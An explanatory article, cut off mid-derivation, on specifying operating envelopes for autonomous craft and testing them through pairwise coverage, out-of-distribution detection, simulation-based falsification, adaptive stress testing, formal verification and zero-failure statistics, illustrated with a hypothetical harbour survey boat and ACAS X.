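Under the new UN road rules, Sidley explains, a carmaker must describe where its system may drive, the type and condition of the roads, their speed limits, the weather and light, and the other road users. The survey boat's operator needs a similar list for the water:

| Parameter | Limit | Five values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The charted approach, at least 10 m outside the reserve | Outer approach, channel, beach side, reserve side, jetty |
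| Wind | Up to 10 m/s | 0, 3, 6, 8, 10 m/s |
| Wave height | Up to 1 m | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 m |
| Visibility | At least 1 km | 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 km |
| Light | Any | Bright sun, overcast, low sun, twilight, night |
| Traffic within 500 m | Any | None, a kayak, a fishing boat, a ferry, several craft |
| Own speed | Up to 6 knots | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 knots |
| State of the craft | Only the faults listed here | No fault, dirty camera, weak radar, low battery, no link to shore |

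The envelope also has to describe the remote operator, who is on call ashore. The operator can order the boat to wait, go home or give other craft more room, but can't steer it and may take three minutes to respond.

Some limits depend on others. After dark, for example, the boat must stay away from the beach because it might not detect a swimmer. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an envelope, and the ways they affect each other its ontology. One of its examples is a car's tightest turn, which depends on the car's speed. A table of ranges gives only the taxonomy, so the operator has to add the beach rule separately.

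It is hard to know how much detail to include in the definition of an operating envelope. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins warn against classifying every object the machine might meet, down to its colour and texture, because developers would build detectors for all of them, needed or not. They recommend starting with a rough list and adding detail when the safety analysis shows it matters. For example, rain may matter because it makes the ground slippery or because it blurs a lens, and nobody can tell which until the designers have chosen the tyres and the camera.

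But a rough list may omit something important that the analysis never reveals. Guidance from the University of York notes that none of the published lists of conditions is guaranteed to be complete. The survey boat's table leaves out tidal currents, and its operator should expect to add rows.

### Three ways to specify an envelope

Road engineers call the envelope an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work. This gives testers a clear statement of intent to test against. But people use the term loosely. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions, one of which covers everything a car can be exposed to on the road, including conditions it wasn't designed for, such as an ice storm. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles* sets a common hierarchy of conditions and a format for writing them down. It is mainly for cars that drive themselves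 under limited conditions, since a car that could drive anywhere would have no limits to list.

The maritime term, operational envelope, also covers people. *Ships and marine technology* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022), a vocabulary for autonomous ships, defines the envelope to include the ship's own condition, the division of responsibility between humans and automation, and the operator's mode of control. An operator may only monitor the ship, issue standing instructions to a whole fleet, influence particular decisions or control a function directly. The survey boat's operator can change the passing distance but leaves the manoeuvre to the boat, which ISO calls tactical control.

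*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) explains why ships need this addition. A large ship costs enough to justify paying someone to supervise it, and it usually moves slowly enough for that person to step in. Software also can't reliably predict what a human at the helm of another ship will do.

They compare two times. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe on its own. The maximum response time is the longest an operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and act. The automation may rely on the operator only if:

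response deadline > maximum response time

Suppose a fishing boat 500 m away approaches the stationary survey boat at 8 knots. It will reach the 150 m limit in about 85 seconds, but the operator may need 180 seconds to respond, so the survey boat must deal with fishing boats by itself. It can wait for the operator's order when fog is forecast two hours ahead.

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a proposal for a third form, the operating envelope specification, which adds measurement. It is a structured description of the driving environment that supports calculations about how a vehicle performs there. *Representing Knowledge about Cyber-Physical Systems and IoT* (Griffor, 2021) divides the data into reference, nominal and actual conditions. For a harbour, the reference data would specify that every channel has a width, the nominal data would give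 a particular channel's width as 60 m, and the actual data would record that a dredger has narrowed it to 35 m until Friday.

Because the specification describes the environment rather than one company's design, testers can use it to compare different vehicles under the same conditions. According to NIST, the measurements also help them write test scenarios and acceptance criteria, such as an acceptable distance from obstacles. A later NIST report (2024) applies the idea to automatic emergency braking. Griffor acknowledges that the amount of information is vast and getting it to the vehicle needs more work.

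The maritime form suits the survey boat best, because the boat's safety depends partly on what the operator can do in time. But each limit should include a measurement, as in NIST's version. A tester can't check for "good visibility" unless someone has specified a distance and an instrument to measure it with.

### Deriving an envelope from recorded data

Experts usually write the envelope before the developers build the system. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, developed a way to derive it afterwards from recorded operations. Every recorded set of conditions becomes an anchor point. A new set of conditions gets a score from each anchor, close to 1 if the two are very similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. The method then combines the scores:

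total score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

If two anchors give 0.8 and 0.5 and the rest give almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Conditions belong to the envelope if their total reaches a threshold. The researchers hold back some of the records and set the threshold so that it excludes no more than an agreed share of them, such as 10%.

The researchers tested the method on simplified vertical and horizontal versions of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, using 622,110 anchor points for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Experts had already defined the true envelope, so the researchers could check the method's results against it. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the envelope. Accepting every point would have been right 79% of the time for the vertical version and 74% for the horizontal one.

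The method also rejected many points that were inside the envelope. With the threshold set for a 10% exclusion rate, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical envelope and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either. These errors are on the safe side, but an operator who relied on this method alone would have to keep the craft out of many conditions it could handle.

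A simpler method draws a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents, around all the data. It does badly when there is a hole in the middle. In a test with a forbidden region inside the vertical envelope, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points there. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once the researchers gave it examples from the region.

The method's most important limitation is that it finds where a system has operated, which may not be where it is safe. If the survey boat had spent a year working dangerously close to kayaks at night, those conditions would be inside its envelope. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as one piece of evidence within a safety case. For the survey boat, a tester could best use the method to check the written table for permitted conditions that the boat has never recorded, and investigate those next.

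### Why nobody can test every combination

The table has eight parameters with five values each, which gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing each combination once on the water would take more than seven years without a break, even if the right weather were always available. A large group of computers could complete that many runs in simulation. But four more parameters with five values each would raise the number to about 244 million, and a single run of each combination would still test only one course for the fishing boat and one moment for it to turn.

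Testers can instead use pairwise testing, which makes sure that every pair of values from different parameters occurs together in at least one run. Eight parameters with five values each form 28 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of values to cover. One run covers 28 of them, such as "night with a kayak" and "night with a dirty camera", so the tester needs at least 700 / 28 = 25 runs. With five values each, 25 runs are enough for at most six parameters. The best known designs for eight parameters need a little over 30.

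Coverage is then easy to report:

pair coverage = pairs of values tested / pairs of values possible

The beach rule removes one pair, night on the beach side, which leaves 699. If the runs have covered 559 of them, pair coverage is 80%. Coverage only measures how many pairs have been tested, because a run counts even if the boat hits something.

Covering every pair of values still leaves most three-way combinations untested. Eight parameters with five values each form 56 groups of three, and each group has 125 combinations, for a total of 7,000. A design with 33 runs covers at most 33 × 56 = 1,848 of them, about a quarter. If the boat fails only at night, near a kayak and with a dirty camera, a pairwise test will probably miss the failure. Covering every three-way combination takes at least 125 runs, and covering every four-way combination takes at least 625. Either design can still miss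 a failure that needs one more condition.

Pairwise testing became popular for ordinary software, where one or two particular settings are enough to trigger many faults. That experience is weaker evidence for neural networks, which may fail because several small difficulties add up. These designs also leave values between the chosen ones untested. For example, the radar might detect a kayak in waves of 0.5 m and 0.75 m but miss it in 0.6 m waves.

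### Regions, edges and interactions

Testers can choose better combinations if they first divide the envelope into regions. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a method for cars in which engineers split the design domain into "micro" domains, set useful bounds on the safety-relevant parameters in each, and link each domain to its own validation tests.

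To simplify the work, Rødseth and colleagues grouped the 20 operations in a Norwegian ship's return voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim into six general types, such as transit in sheltered water. If the ship changes routes, its owner would in principle only have to prove that the new conditions fall inside the ones already approved. This requirement is slightly too lenient for the survey boat, because another harbour might have the same wind and depth but skippers who habitually cut across the channel, and the table has no parameter for that.

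Rødseth and colleagues also require that, for each of the ship's functions, every condition in the envelope belongs to exactly one mode of control. The same rule works for test regions, because a gap would leave conditions untested and an overlap would let a tester choose where to count a failure. For the survey boat, a run belongs to the first row that fits:

| Region | Runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
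| Any fault in the craft, day or night | 2,000 |
| Night, with small craft within 500 m | 3,000 |
| Other night work | 500 |
| Twilight | 1,500 |
| Daylight, beach side | 1,500 |
| Daylight elsewhere, with craft within 500 m | 1,000 |
| Daylight elsewhere, with no craft nearby | 500 |

Night work near small craft gets the most test runs, although it is only a small part of the boat's service. A kayak may carry one weak light, which lights on shore can hide. The tester reports each region separately because pooling them could mask a high failure rate at night. The first region covers a mixture of conditions, so if violations appear there, the tester should split it by fault and by lighting.

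Dividing the operating envelope into regions leaves differences within each region untested, so a few runs can represent a region only if the boat behaves similarly throughout it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods depend on being able to divide or bound a system's possible behaviour in this way. This is harder for AI agents that choose their own information sources and remember earlier tasks, although claims about a narrow, well-defined mission may still be possible. A survey boat that kept learning at sea would have a similar problem, so its operator should keep the software fixed between approvals.

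The edges of the envelope need extra runs, because a system that works in the middle may fail near a limit. For waves, the tester might use 0.95 m, 1 m and 1.05 m. Beyond the limit, the boat must instead recognise that it has left its envelope and respond safely. Testers can also combine extremes. Two extreme values for each of the eight parameters give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. But edge tests miss failures in the middle of the envelope, such as at twilight, when the boat may switch from cameras to radar.

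Where the hazard analysis suggests that conditions make each other worse, the tester should try every combination of them. For example, light, traffic and visibility all affect whether the boat detects a kayak, and their 125 combinations are few enough to test. This method covers only the interactions that somebody suspected. Search algorithms, which use the results of earlier runs to choose the next, can find some of the others.

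### Leaving the envelope safely

The survey boat can stay inside its operating envelope despite some faults. ISO calls an event tolerable if the system has a designed response that keeps it inside. A dirty camera is tolerable if the boat slows to 3 knots and relies more on its radar. If the radar then fails, the boat has no response that keeps it inside the envelope, so it must enter its planned fallback state.

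Osborne and Hawkins add an intermediate step, a reduced domain in which a machine may continue under tighter restrictions after a fault or a change in its surroundings. This is useful because a boat shouldn't have to abandon its survey every time water splashes on the lens. But each set of restrictions defines a new envelope that testers also have to cover.

Stopping can be the wrong fallback. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes more than half a dozen robotaxis that stopped in a San Francisco street in June 2022 and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Both incidents happened inside the cars' permitted domain. Rødseth and colleagues point out that a ship may have no fully safe state, because it can drift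 into danger even with its engine stopped, so they use the term "minimum risk condition".

In their example, the ship's controller asks the operator to take over when traffic gets too dense. It keeps control while it waits, and if the operator doesn't respond by the deadline, it goes to the minimum risk condition, which could mean stopping and holding position. The survey boat should first leave the channel, then hold position at a marked waiting place. If its engine has failed, it should show its lights and alert the operator. It should also drop anchor, unless it is over seagrass and in no danger of hitting anyone.

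A handover also fails if the person isn't ready. In 2018 a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian whom it had detected 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car failed to predict her path and didn't slow down. Its design relied on the driver to take over, but Thieme and colleagues recount that the driver was looking at a phone.

Leaving the envelope isn't necessarily the machine's fault. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal to replace "violation" in the UN guidance for automated cars with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" (ODD is the operational design domain). Testers, likewise, should not fail the survey boat because fog suddenly cuts visibility to 300 m, but they should fail it if it carries on surveying.

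### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Instruments can check some limits directly, such as the boat's 10 m/s wind limit, but no instrument measures whether its vision system has learned to recognise the object ahead. Engineers use out-of-distribution detection for this, which is software that looks for inputs unlike the AI's training data. A typical detector scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

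An unfamiliar input can still be inside the envelope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs as an example. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the envelope, so a check against the written envelope would catch it. The check would miss a rare European sign, which is inside the envelope even though the AI may have seen too few examples to learn it. It would also miss any European sign that the AI failed to learn because of how the developers trained it.

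Familiar objects can also look different under new conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The same kayak then has different brightness and contrast. Faults can cause a similar shift, for example when a camera starts to blur or a program reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius.

To test a detector, engineers show it inputs already labelled as familiar or unfamiliar and count the missed alarms, which let the boat continue when it shouldn't, and the false alarms, which interrupt it needlessly. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms but usually causes more false ones. If the survey boat checks one image a second and 1% of familiar images trigger an alarm, the operator will get 36 false alarms an hour and will probably start to ignore them. Requiring several alarms in a row would help less than one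 might expect, because consecutive images are similar and tend to trigger the same false alarms.

The unfamiliar test images must also differ in kind from those the developers used to set the threshold. A detector that recognises fog may still miss glare or floating weed. A detector that is itself a neural network also has limits. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their comparison because each would need its own training, safety evidence and envelope.

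Finally, testers have to check the detector as part of the whole boat. At 6 knots, the boat travels more than 60 m into a fog bank if the detector takes 20 seconds to respond. The test should run from the moment visibility falls below 1 km until the boat reaches its waiting place, and the boat must stay at least 150 m from crewed craft throughout.

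## Searching for violations in simulation, and proving there are none

A pairwise test plan fixes every run in advance. If the survey boat passes a kayak with only 5 m to spare in run 12, run 13 still goes ahead as planned, perhaps in bright sun with no other craft around. A search method that engineers call falsification would follow up the near miss by slightly changing the waves or the kayak's course to see whether the boat then commits a violation.

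*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification from testing and verification. Testing checks whether a system meets a requirement under some chosen conditions, and verification proves that it does so under all allowed conditions. Falsification looks for a counterexample, a set of conditions under which the system breaks the requirement. One counterexample refutes "always at least 150 m", however many other runs have passed.

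### What random sampling costs

The simplest way to look for violations is to draw conditions at random from a model of ordinary traffic. Testers need such runs to estimate how often violations occur, but finding a violation this way is slow. If 1 in 10,000 night runs ends in a violation, a tester needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a minute per run, that takes three weeks on one computer, and the violation may come from a fault that was already known.

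Violations are rare in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces US government figures for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. In a set of almost 6 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X was about 1 in 5,700. Lee and colleagues also ran random sampling and a guided search on 100 starting encounters, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. The guided search found more near mid-air collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

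Testers can improve on random sampling with little extra computation and without running a search. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* spreads ship encounters evenly over their possible range with Sobol sequences, which are series of numbers that avoid the clumps and gaps of random draws. It then uses preset rules to pick out the hazardous encounters. Testers therefore don't have to simulate ships that would never have met, but the rules are based only on the traffic, so they can't show where a particular ship's software is weak.

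### Minimising the safety margin

A falsification search needs a simulator, a range for each condition it may change, and a safety margin that is negative when there is a violation, such as the smallest distance to a crewed craft minus 150 m. The search simulates a scenario, calculates the margin, and repeats this with new conditions chosen to lower the margin. It stops when the margin turns negative or time runs out, then reports the lowest margin it found and the conditions that produced it.

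The simplest search keeps any change that lowers the margin and undoes the rest, so it can easily get stuck. With a kayak approaching from the left, for example, every small change might raise the margin, even though a kayak approaching from the right would cause a violation. One remedy, simulated annealing, accepts some changes that raise the margin early on and fewer as the search continues. Another is to run the search from several starting points.

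To guide the search, the margin also has to start shrinking before conditions are bad enough to turn it negative. Suppose the survey boat detects a kayak at 400 m in waves of up to 0.6 m, and doesn't detect it in higher ones. The margin then barely changes between flat water and 0.6 m waves, so nothing leads the search towards higher waves. The tester can have the search also minimise something that changes earlier, such as the detector's confidence that it has found a kayak.

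A more basic problem is that the lowest margin may come from an absurd scenario. A search that can steer a fishing boat without restriction will probably make it chase the survey boat around the harbour.

### Looking for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues developed, searches for the most likely way to reach a failure. A learning agent, a program that improves by trial and error, controls the disturbances. These are the things around the system that vary by chance, such as wind, sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres. The agent can't change the system under test. At each step of a run it picks a disturbance, the simulator moves forward, and the agent receives a reward:

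| Moment in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p, where p is the likelihood of the chosen disturbance |
| The end, if there was a failure | R, a constant that is zero or positive |
| The end, if there was no failure | −d, where d is the distance by which the run missed a failure |

The agent can tell from the miss distance which of two safe runs came closer to failing. The logarithms penalise unlikely disturbances. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so if R is far enough above −d, the most likely path to a failure earns the highest total reward.

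Suppose a fishing boat can get too close to the survey boat in two ways. It could make three slight turns, each with a probability of 10%, which would add 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 to the agent's score. Or it could make one sudden U-turn with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which would add −11.5. All else being equal, the agent chooses the slight turns, even if the U-turn would bring the boats closer together.

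Testing ACAS X was also difficult because Lee and colleagues received it as compiled software with its internal state hidden. Their agent therefore chose seeds, the numbers that initialise the simulator's random number generator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) notes that this also means the agent doesn't have to control the sensor, aircraft and pilot models explicitly. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. It builds a tree of these continuations and spends most of its time on branches that have scored well, while still trying some less explored ones.

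Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, with every aircraft carrying the system. The simulated pilots followed every instruction exactly, responding 5 seconds after the first and 3 seconds after each later one. The agent chose what the pilots did when they weren't following an instruction. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Neither figure is a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the agent then made things worse.

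The causes of the violations are more useful to know than their number. In one encounter, ACAS X issued an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the 5 seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below, and the system reversed its instruction too late.

Another failure required three aircraft. ACAS X uses messages between pairs of aircraft to decide which one climbs and which one descends. If one aircraft gets conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they go around it. In rare cases, all three got conflicting messages, received the same instruction and closed in on each other without separating vertically. The teams behind ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, already knew about this problem and were working on it. The search found it independently, which is good evidence that the method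 works.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the agent when only one of them failed. They kept the ten highest-reward paths from each of 2,700 starting encounters. They found 28 near mid-air collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and the reverse search found 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X alerts pilots later, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time to react when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The survey boat's developer could compare each software update with the previous version in the same way, to find encounters that the update handles worse.

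In simulated tests at sea, the difficulty has been making the other ships behave realistically. Sitorus and colleagues explain that when an agent sets a ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, the ship may jerk about or keep steering at its target. An earlier version of their method therefore let the agent choose only waypoints. The agent could choose a new waypoint only when the ship reached the previous one, and each had to be further along the route. With the agent controlling one ship, that version found near-collisions but no collisions.

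The 2026 version controls several ships, penalises abrupt course changes and uses a network with memory because parts of the simulator are hidden from the agent. Sitorus and colleagues report that it generates realistic scenarios that lead to collisions and generalises to other traffic situations. Testers should still check how the ships cooperate, because even if three skippers each make a plausible turn, it may be very unlikely that all three would turn at the worst moment.

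### Covering a whole region with a statistical model

Most searches can only find a violation or end inconclusively. In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben and colleagues (2022) propose one that can also conclude that the system passes. It takes a simulator, a range for each condition, and requirements written in temporal logic, which are used to calculate a safety margin for every run. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these margins to estimate the margin of every scenario that hasn't been run yet. It also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which is small near tested scenarios and large far from them.

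The search picks its next run where the estimated margin is low or the uncertainty is high. A simple rule can combine the two by subtracting twice the standard deviation from the estimate. Suppose one scenario has an estimated margin of +60 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and another has +70 m with a standard deviation of 50 m. The cautious estimates are +40 m and −30 m, so the search runs the second scenario next. If the simulator returns +75 m, the uncertainty there shrinks and the search moves on. It stops when it finds a violation, or when it has covered the whole range to the confidence the tester asked for.

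Torben and colleagues tried this on the collision avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. They wrote requirements for keeping a safe distance, following the collision regulations and completing the mission. The mission requirement matters because a vessel that stayed docked would easily meet the other two. They report that the method finished in a feasible time and found violations that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by brute force.

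A pass from this method is weaker than a proof. The model assumes that similar scenarios have similar margins, so if the boat loses track of a kayak only in a narrow band of wave heights between two tested scenarios, the model will predict with high confidence that the boat is safe there, and the prediction will be wrong. The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of parameters, so a tester would probably have to split the survey boat's eight parameters between several searches.

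Once testers know one scenario that passes and a similar one that fails, they can look for the boundary between them to show the operator where to set a limit. If only one condition varies, they can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change from pass to fail, and repeat. Each run halves the range, so six runs narrow a range of 4 knots to less than 0.1 knots. This assumes that the result changes only once within the range. If several conditions vary, the boundary is a surface. Testers can then use a Gaussian process to estimate the margin by which the system passes or fails, and choose runs where that estimate is close to zero.

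### A night search with the survey boat

All the numbers in this example are invented. A kayaker with one white lamp paddles towards the survey boat at night. The boat starts an avoiding turn when its software estimates that the kayak is 250 m away, and the gap shrinks by another 40 m during the turn. The search may change the height of the waves and the angle between the kayak and the jetty lights, as seen from the boat. It starts from a random point:

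| Run | Waves | Angle to jetty lights | True distance when the turn begins | Closest distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 35° | 248 m | 208 m | +58 m |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 35° | 240 m | 200 m | +50 m |
| 3 | 0.4 m | 15° | 226 m | 186 m | +36 m |
| 4 | 0.3 m | 15° | 231 m | 191 m | +41 m |
| 5 | 0.6 m | 15° | 214 m | 174 m | +24 m |
| 6 | 0.6 m | 5° | 196 m | 156 m | +6 m |
| 7 | 0.7 m | 2° | 158 m | 118 m | −32 m |

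Run 4 raised the margin, so the search returned to the conditions of run 3 and tried higher waves instead. It found a violation in run 7.

The log of run 7 shows that the software estimated that the kayak was 250 m away when it was 158 m away. The radar had lost the kayak among the waves. The camera software then confused the kayak's lamp with a light on a much more distant jetty, almost directly behind the kayak.

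The engineer replays the run with one condition changed at a time. With the same waves but the kayak 35° from the lights, the margin is +38 m. With the lights behind the kayak but waves of only 0.2 m, it is +44 m. The violation therefore requires both the higher waves and the lights behind the kayak. The engineer could not have targeted this combination with a pairwise test, because the operating envelope table had no row for lights on shore. The engineer now adds one.

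The next step is to find the wave height at which the boat starts to fail. With the kayak 2° from the lights, the boat passes in 0.2 m waves and fails in 0.7 m waves. Four more runs, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow that height to between 0.54 m and 0.58 m. The operator could choose not to send the boat out at night when waves exceed 0.4 m, which leaves some margin for simulator error.

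Meanwhile, the developer changes the software so that it treats a kayak lost by the radar as still near its last known position. The tester then has to search the whole night region again, because the new rule might make the boat get in a ferry's way while dodging kayaks that left long ago.

### Edge cases written by language models

A numerical search can only vary the conditions it is given, but a language model can read a description of the craft and its surroundings and suggest situations in words. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) built a system that does this on a laptop. They tested it on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles.

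One language model writes four scenarios at a time, as lists of coordinates with a short description. A different model criticises them, because the researchers had noticed confirmation bias when a model reviewed its own work. The first model revises the scenarios, and the robot attempts each one 50 times in the simulator. If the robot succeeds in 45 attempts or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, the model must write scenarios unlike its recent ones.

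Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these scenarios with two random sets of the same size, running each scenario 50 times for a total of 25,600 attempts per set. The robot completed its task in 82.0% of attempts with 1 to 10 randomly placed obstacles, and in 79.6% with 5 to 10. It did worse and collided more in the language models' scenarios. In one of the hardest, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it failed 22 of 50 attempts and collided 89 times.

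Part of this advantage may come from crowding. The language models usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random sets had fewer on average. A random set that always used the maximum would be a fairer comparison. The success rate also understates the danger, because a collision doesn't end an attempt. In an earlier version of the cluster scenario, the robot collided 144 times, yet 43 of its 50 attempts counted as successes.

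The descriptions are useful because they can give an engineer a cause to investigate as well as coordinates. Two of the three for the worst scenarios mentioned a dense cluster near the start. But the models covered less of the range than random placement did, and tended to arrange obstacles in regular patterns. Some scenarios broke the rules by having more than 10 obstacles, which a simple automatic check could have caught, and some revisions made a hard scenario easy. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement random generation. Their obstacles were also stationary, so the method has not yet been shown to produce good scenarios for a harbour full of moving boats.

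### How a search can mislead

A search will exploit anything that lowers the margin, including simulator mistakes. If simulated kayaks can pass through the breakwater, the search will soon find a case where one comes out right in front of the boat. That mistake is obvious in a replay, but omissions are harder to notice. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early warnings that tell pilots about nearby traffic, so its pilots blundered into each other more often than real ones would. It also gave ACAS X perfect sensor readings, which may have hidden other failures.

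Some scenarios found by search are physically possible but hard to believe. In one ACAS X encounter, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. The reward didn't prevent this because it penalised only unlikely events after the start. In other encounters, pilots flew in the opposite direction to their instruction for the whole 5-second delay before obeying it.

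Testers can restrict what the other craft may do, but too many restrictions can exclude realistic behaviour. For example, teenagers in a real harbour will probably paddle up to an uncrewed boat to see what it does, but a traffic model based on ordinary harbour records won't include this.

There are also collisions that no pilot could avoid. In some of the ACAS X encounters, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other. The designers could make the system intervene earlier, but pilots would then get more needless alerts. Similarly, a fishing boat that turns towards the survey boat from 160 m away at 8 knots crosses the 150 m limit in under 3 seconds.

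The tester should record such a run as a violation, then replay it with other manoeuvres or with the model skipper that the safety standard uses for comparison. If any of them keeps clear, the survey boat's software could have done better. If none does, the replay should start a minute earlier, because a careful skipper might never have passed so close. The side-by-side search with TCAS doesn't have this problem, because it finds only failures that another system avoided.

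A search can also return the same failure many times. The 28 near mid-air collisions that only ACAS X had came from 10 starting encounters, and the 39 that only TCAS had came from 22. TCAS therefore did 39% worse when counting collisions and 120% worse when counting starting encounters. If the night search continued from run 7, it could produce hundreds of violations in waves of 0.71 m, 0.72 m and so on, all with the same cause. The tester should group violations by cause, and block or fix each cause before searching for the next.

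An unsuccessful search does not prove that a system is safe. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near mid-air collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it. A tester can check the search by planting a fault, for example by making the survey boat ignore every kayak on its left. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none. If it finds the fault, this shows only that it can find faults of that kind.

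### Proving that no violation exists

Formal verification aims to rule out violations altogether. For a neural network that steers a craft, the proof usually covers a mathematical model that combines the network with the craft's equations of motion. It shows that from any starting state in a given set, and with any disturbance within given limits, the craft stays out of the unsafe states for a given time. For the survey boat, the proof might show that if one fishing boat starts 400 to 410 m away and holds a steady course at up to 8 knots, the two boats will stay at least 150 m apart for the next 60 seconds.

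There are infinitely many such starting states, so a common method follows them all at once as a set. It calculates every command the network could give for any state in the set, then every state those commands could lead to a moment later, and repeats this until the time is up. The exact sets quickly become too complicated, so the method replaces each with a simpler shape that contains it, such as a box. If none of these shapes touches the unsafe states, the proof is complete.

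The boxes tend to grow. Suppose the gap is between 400 and 410 m, and the network's possible commands shrink it by 1 to 3 m in the next second. The new gap is between 397 and 409 m. If the same limits apply every second, the lower end is 151 m after 83 seconds and 148 m after 84, when the proof fails.

The boat may still be safe. The network might let the gap shrink by 3 m only when the fishing boat is far away, but the box doesn't record which command goes with which distance. A failed proof of this kind therefore isn't a counterexample, and in practice proofs work for short periods.

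Smaller boxes reduce the error, but their number soon becomes unmanageable. Describing the survey boat and one fishing boat takes at least six numbers: two for their relative position, two for their speeds and two for their headings. Dividing the range of each number into ten parts gives a million boxes. Each additional vessel adds four numbers and multiplies the number of boxes by 10,000, so the survey boat and three other vessels require 10¹⁴ boxes.

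The network itself adds more cases to check. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical learned controller as small, with 2 to 6 hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each. In a common type of network, each node is either on or off for a given input, so even the smallest of these controllers, with 64 nodes, has 2⁶⁴ combinations (about 18 billion billion). Verification software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work still grows steeply with the size of the network.

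Hobbs and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that formal verification of neural networks was still limited to small state spaces and short time horizons, and was impractical for complex spacecraft control. Their approach is to search for failures early, in simple simulations where each run takes little compute, and to add safeguards that enforce hard limits in flight.

Another option is a controller that is easier to reason about. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes how Dietrich and colleagues used symbolic control to dock a scale model of a ship with safety guarantees. Symbolic control typically divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and works out in advance which commands are safe in each. That suits docking, where the ship moves slowly in a small area, but the number of cells grows in the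 same way as the number of boxes.

A proof also depends on assumptions about what the model leaves out. Nobody can write equations for every image a camera might record in a harbour, so a proof about steering usually assumes that position estimates are accurate to within some limit. The survey boat turns when it estimates that it is 250 m from another craft, which allows for an overestimate of up to 60 m. In run 7 of the night search, the software overestimated the distance by 92 m. The boat would still have passed 118 m from the kayak despite a valid proof, because the error exceeded the limit that the proof assumed.

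## How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the developer fixes the fault that made the survey boat confuse a kayak's lamp with a jetty light. The tester then puts the boat through 100 night encounters with small craft and sees no violations. This is encouraging, but a boat that fails in 1 encounter in 100 would still have a 37% chance of a clean record.

### The zero-failure limit

Let p be the probability that a run ends in a violation. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

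(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

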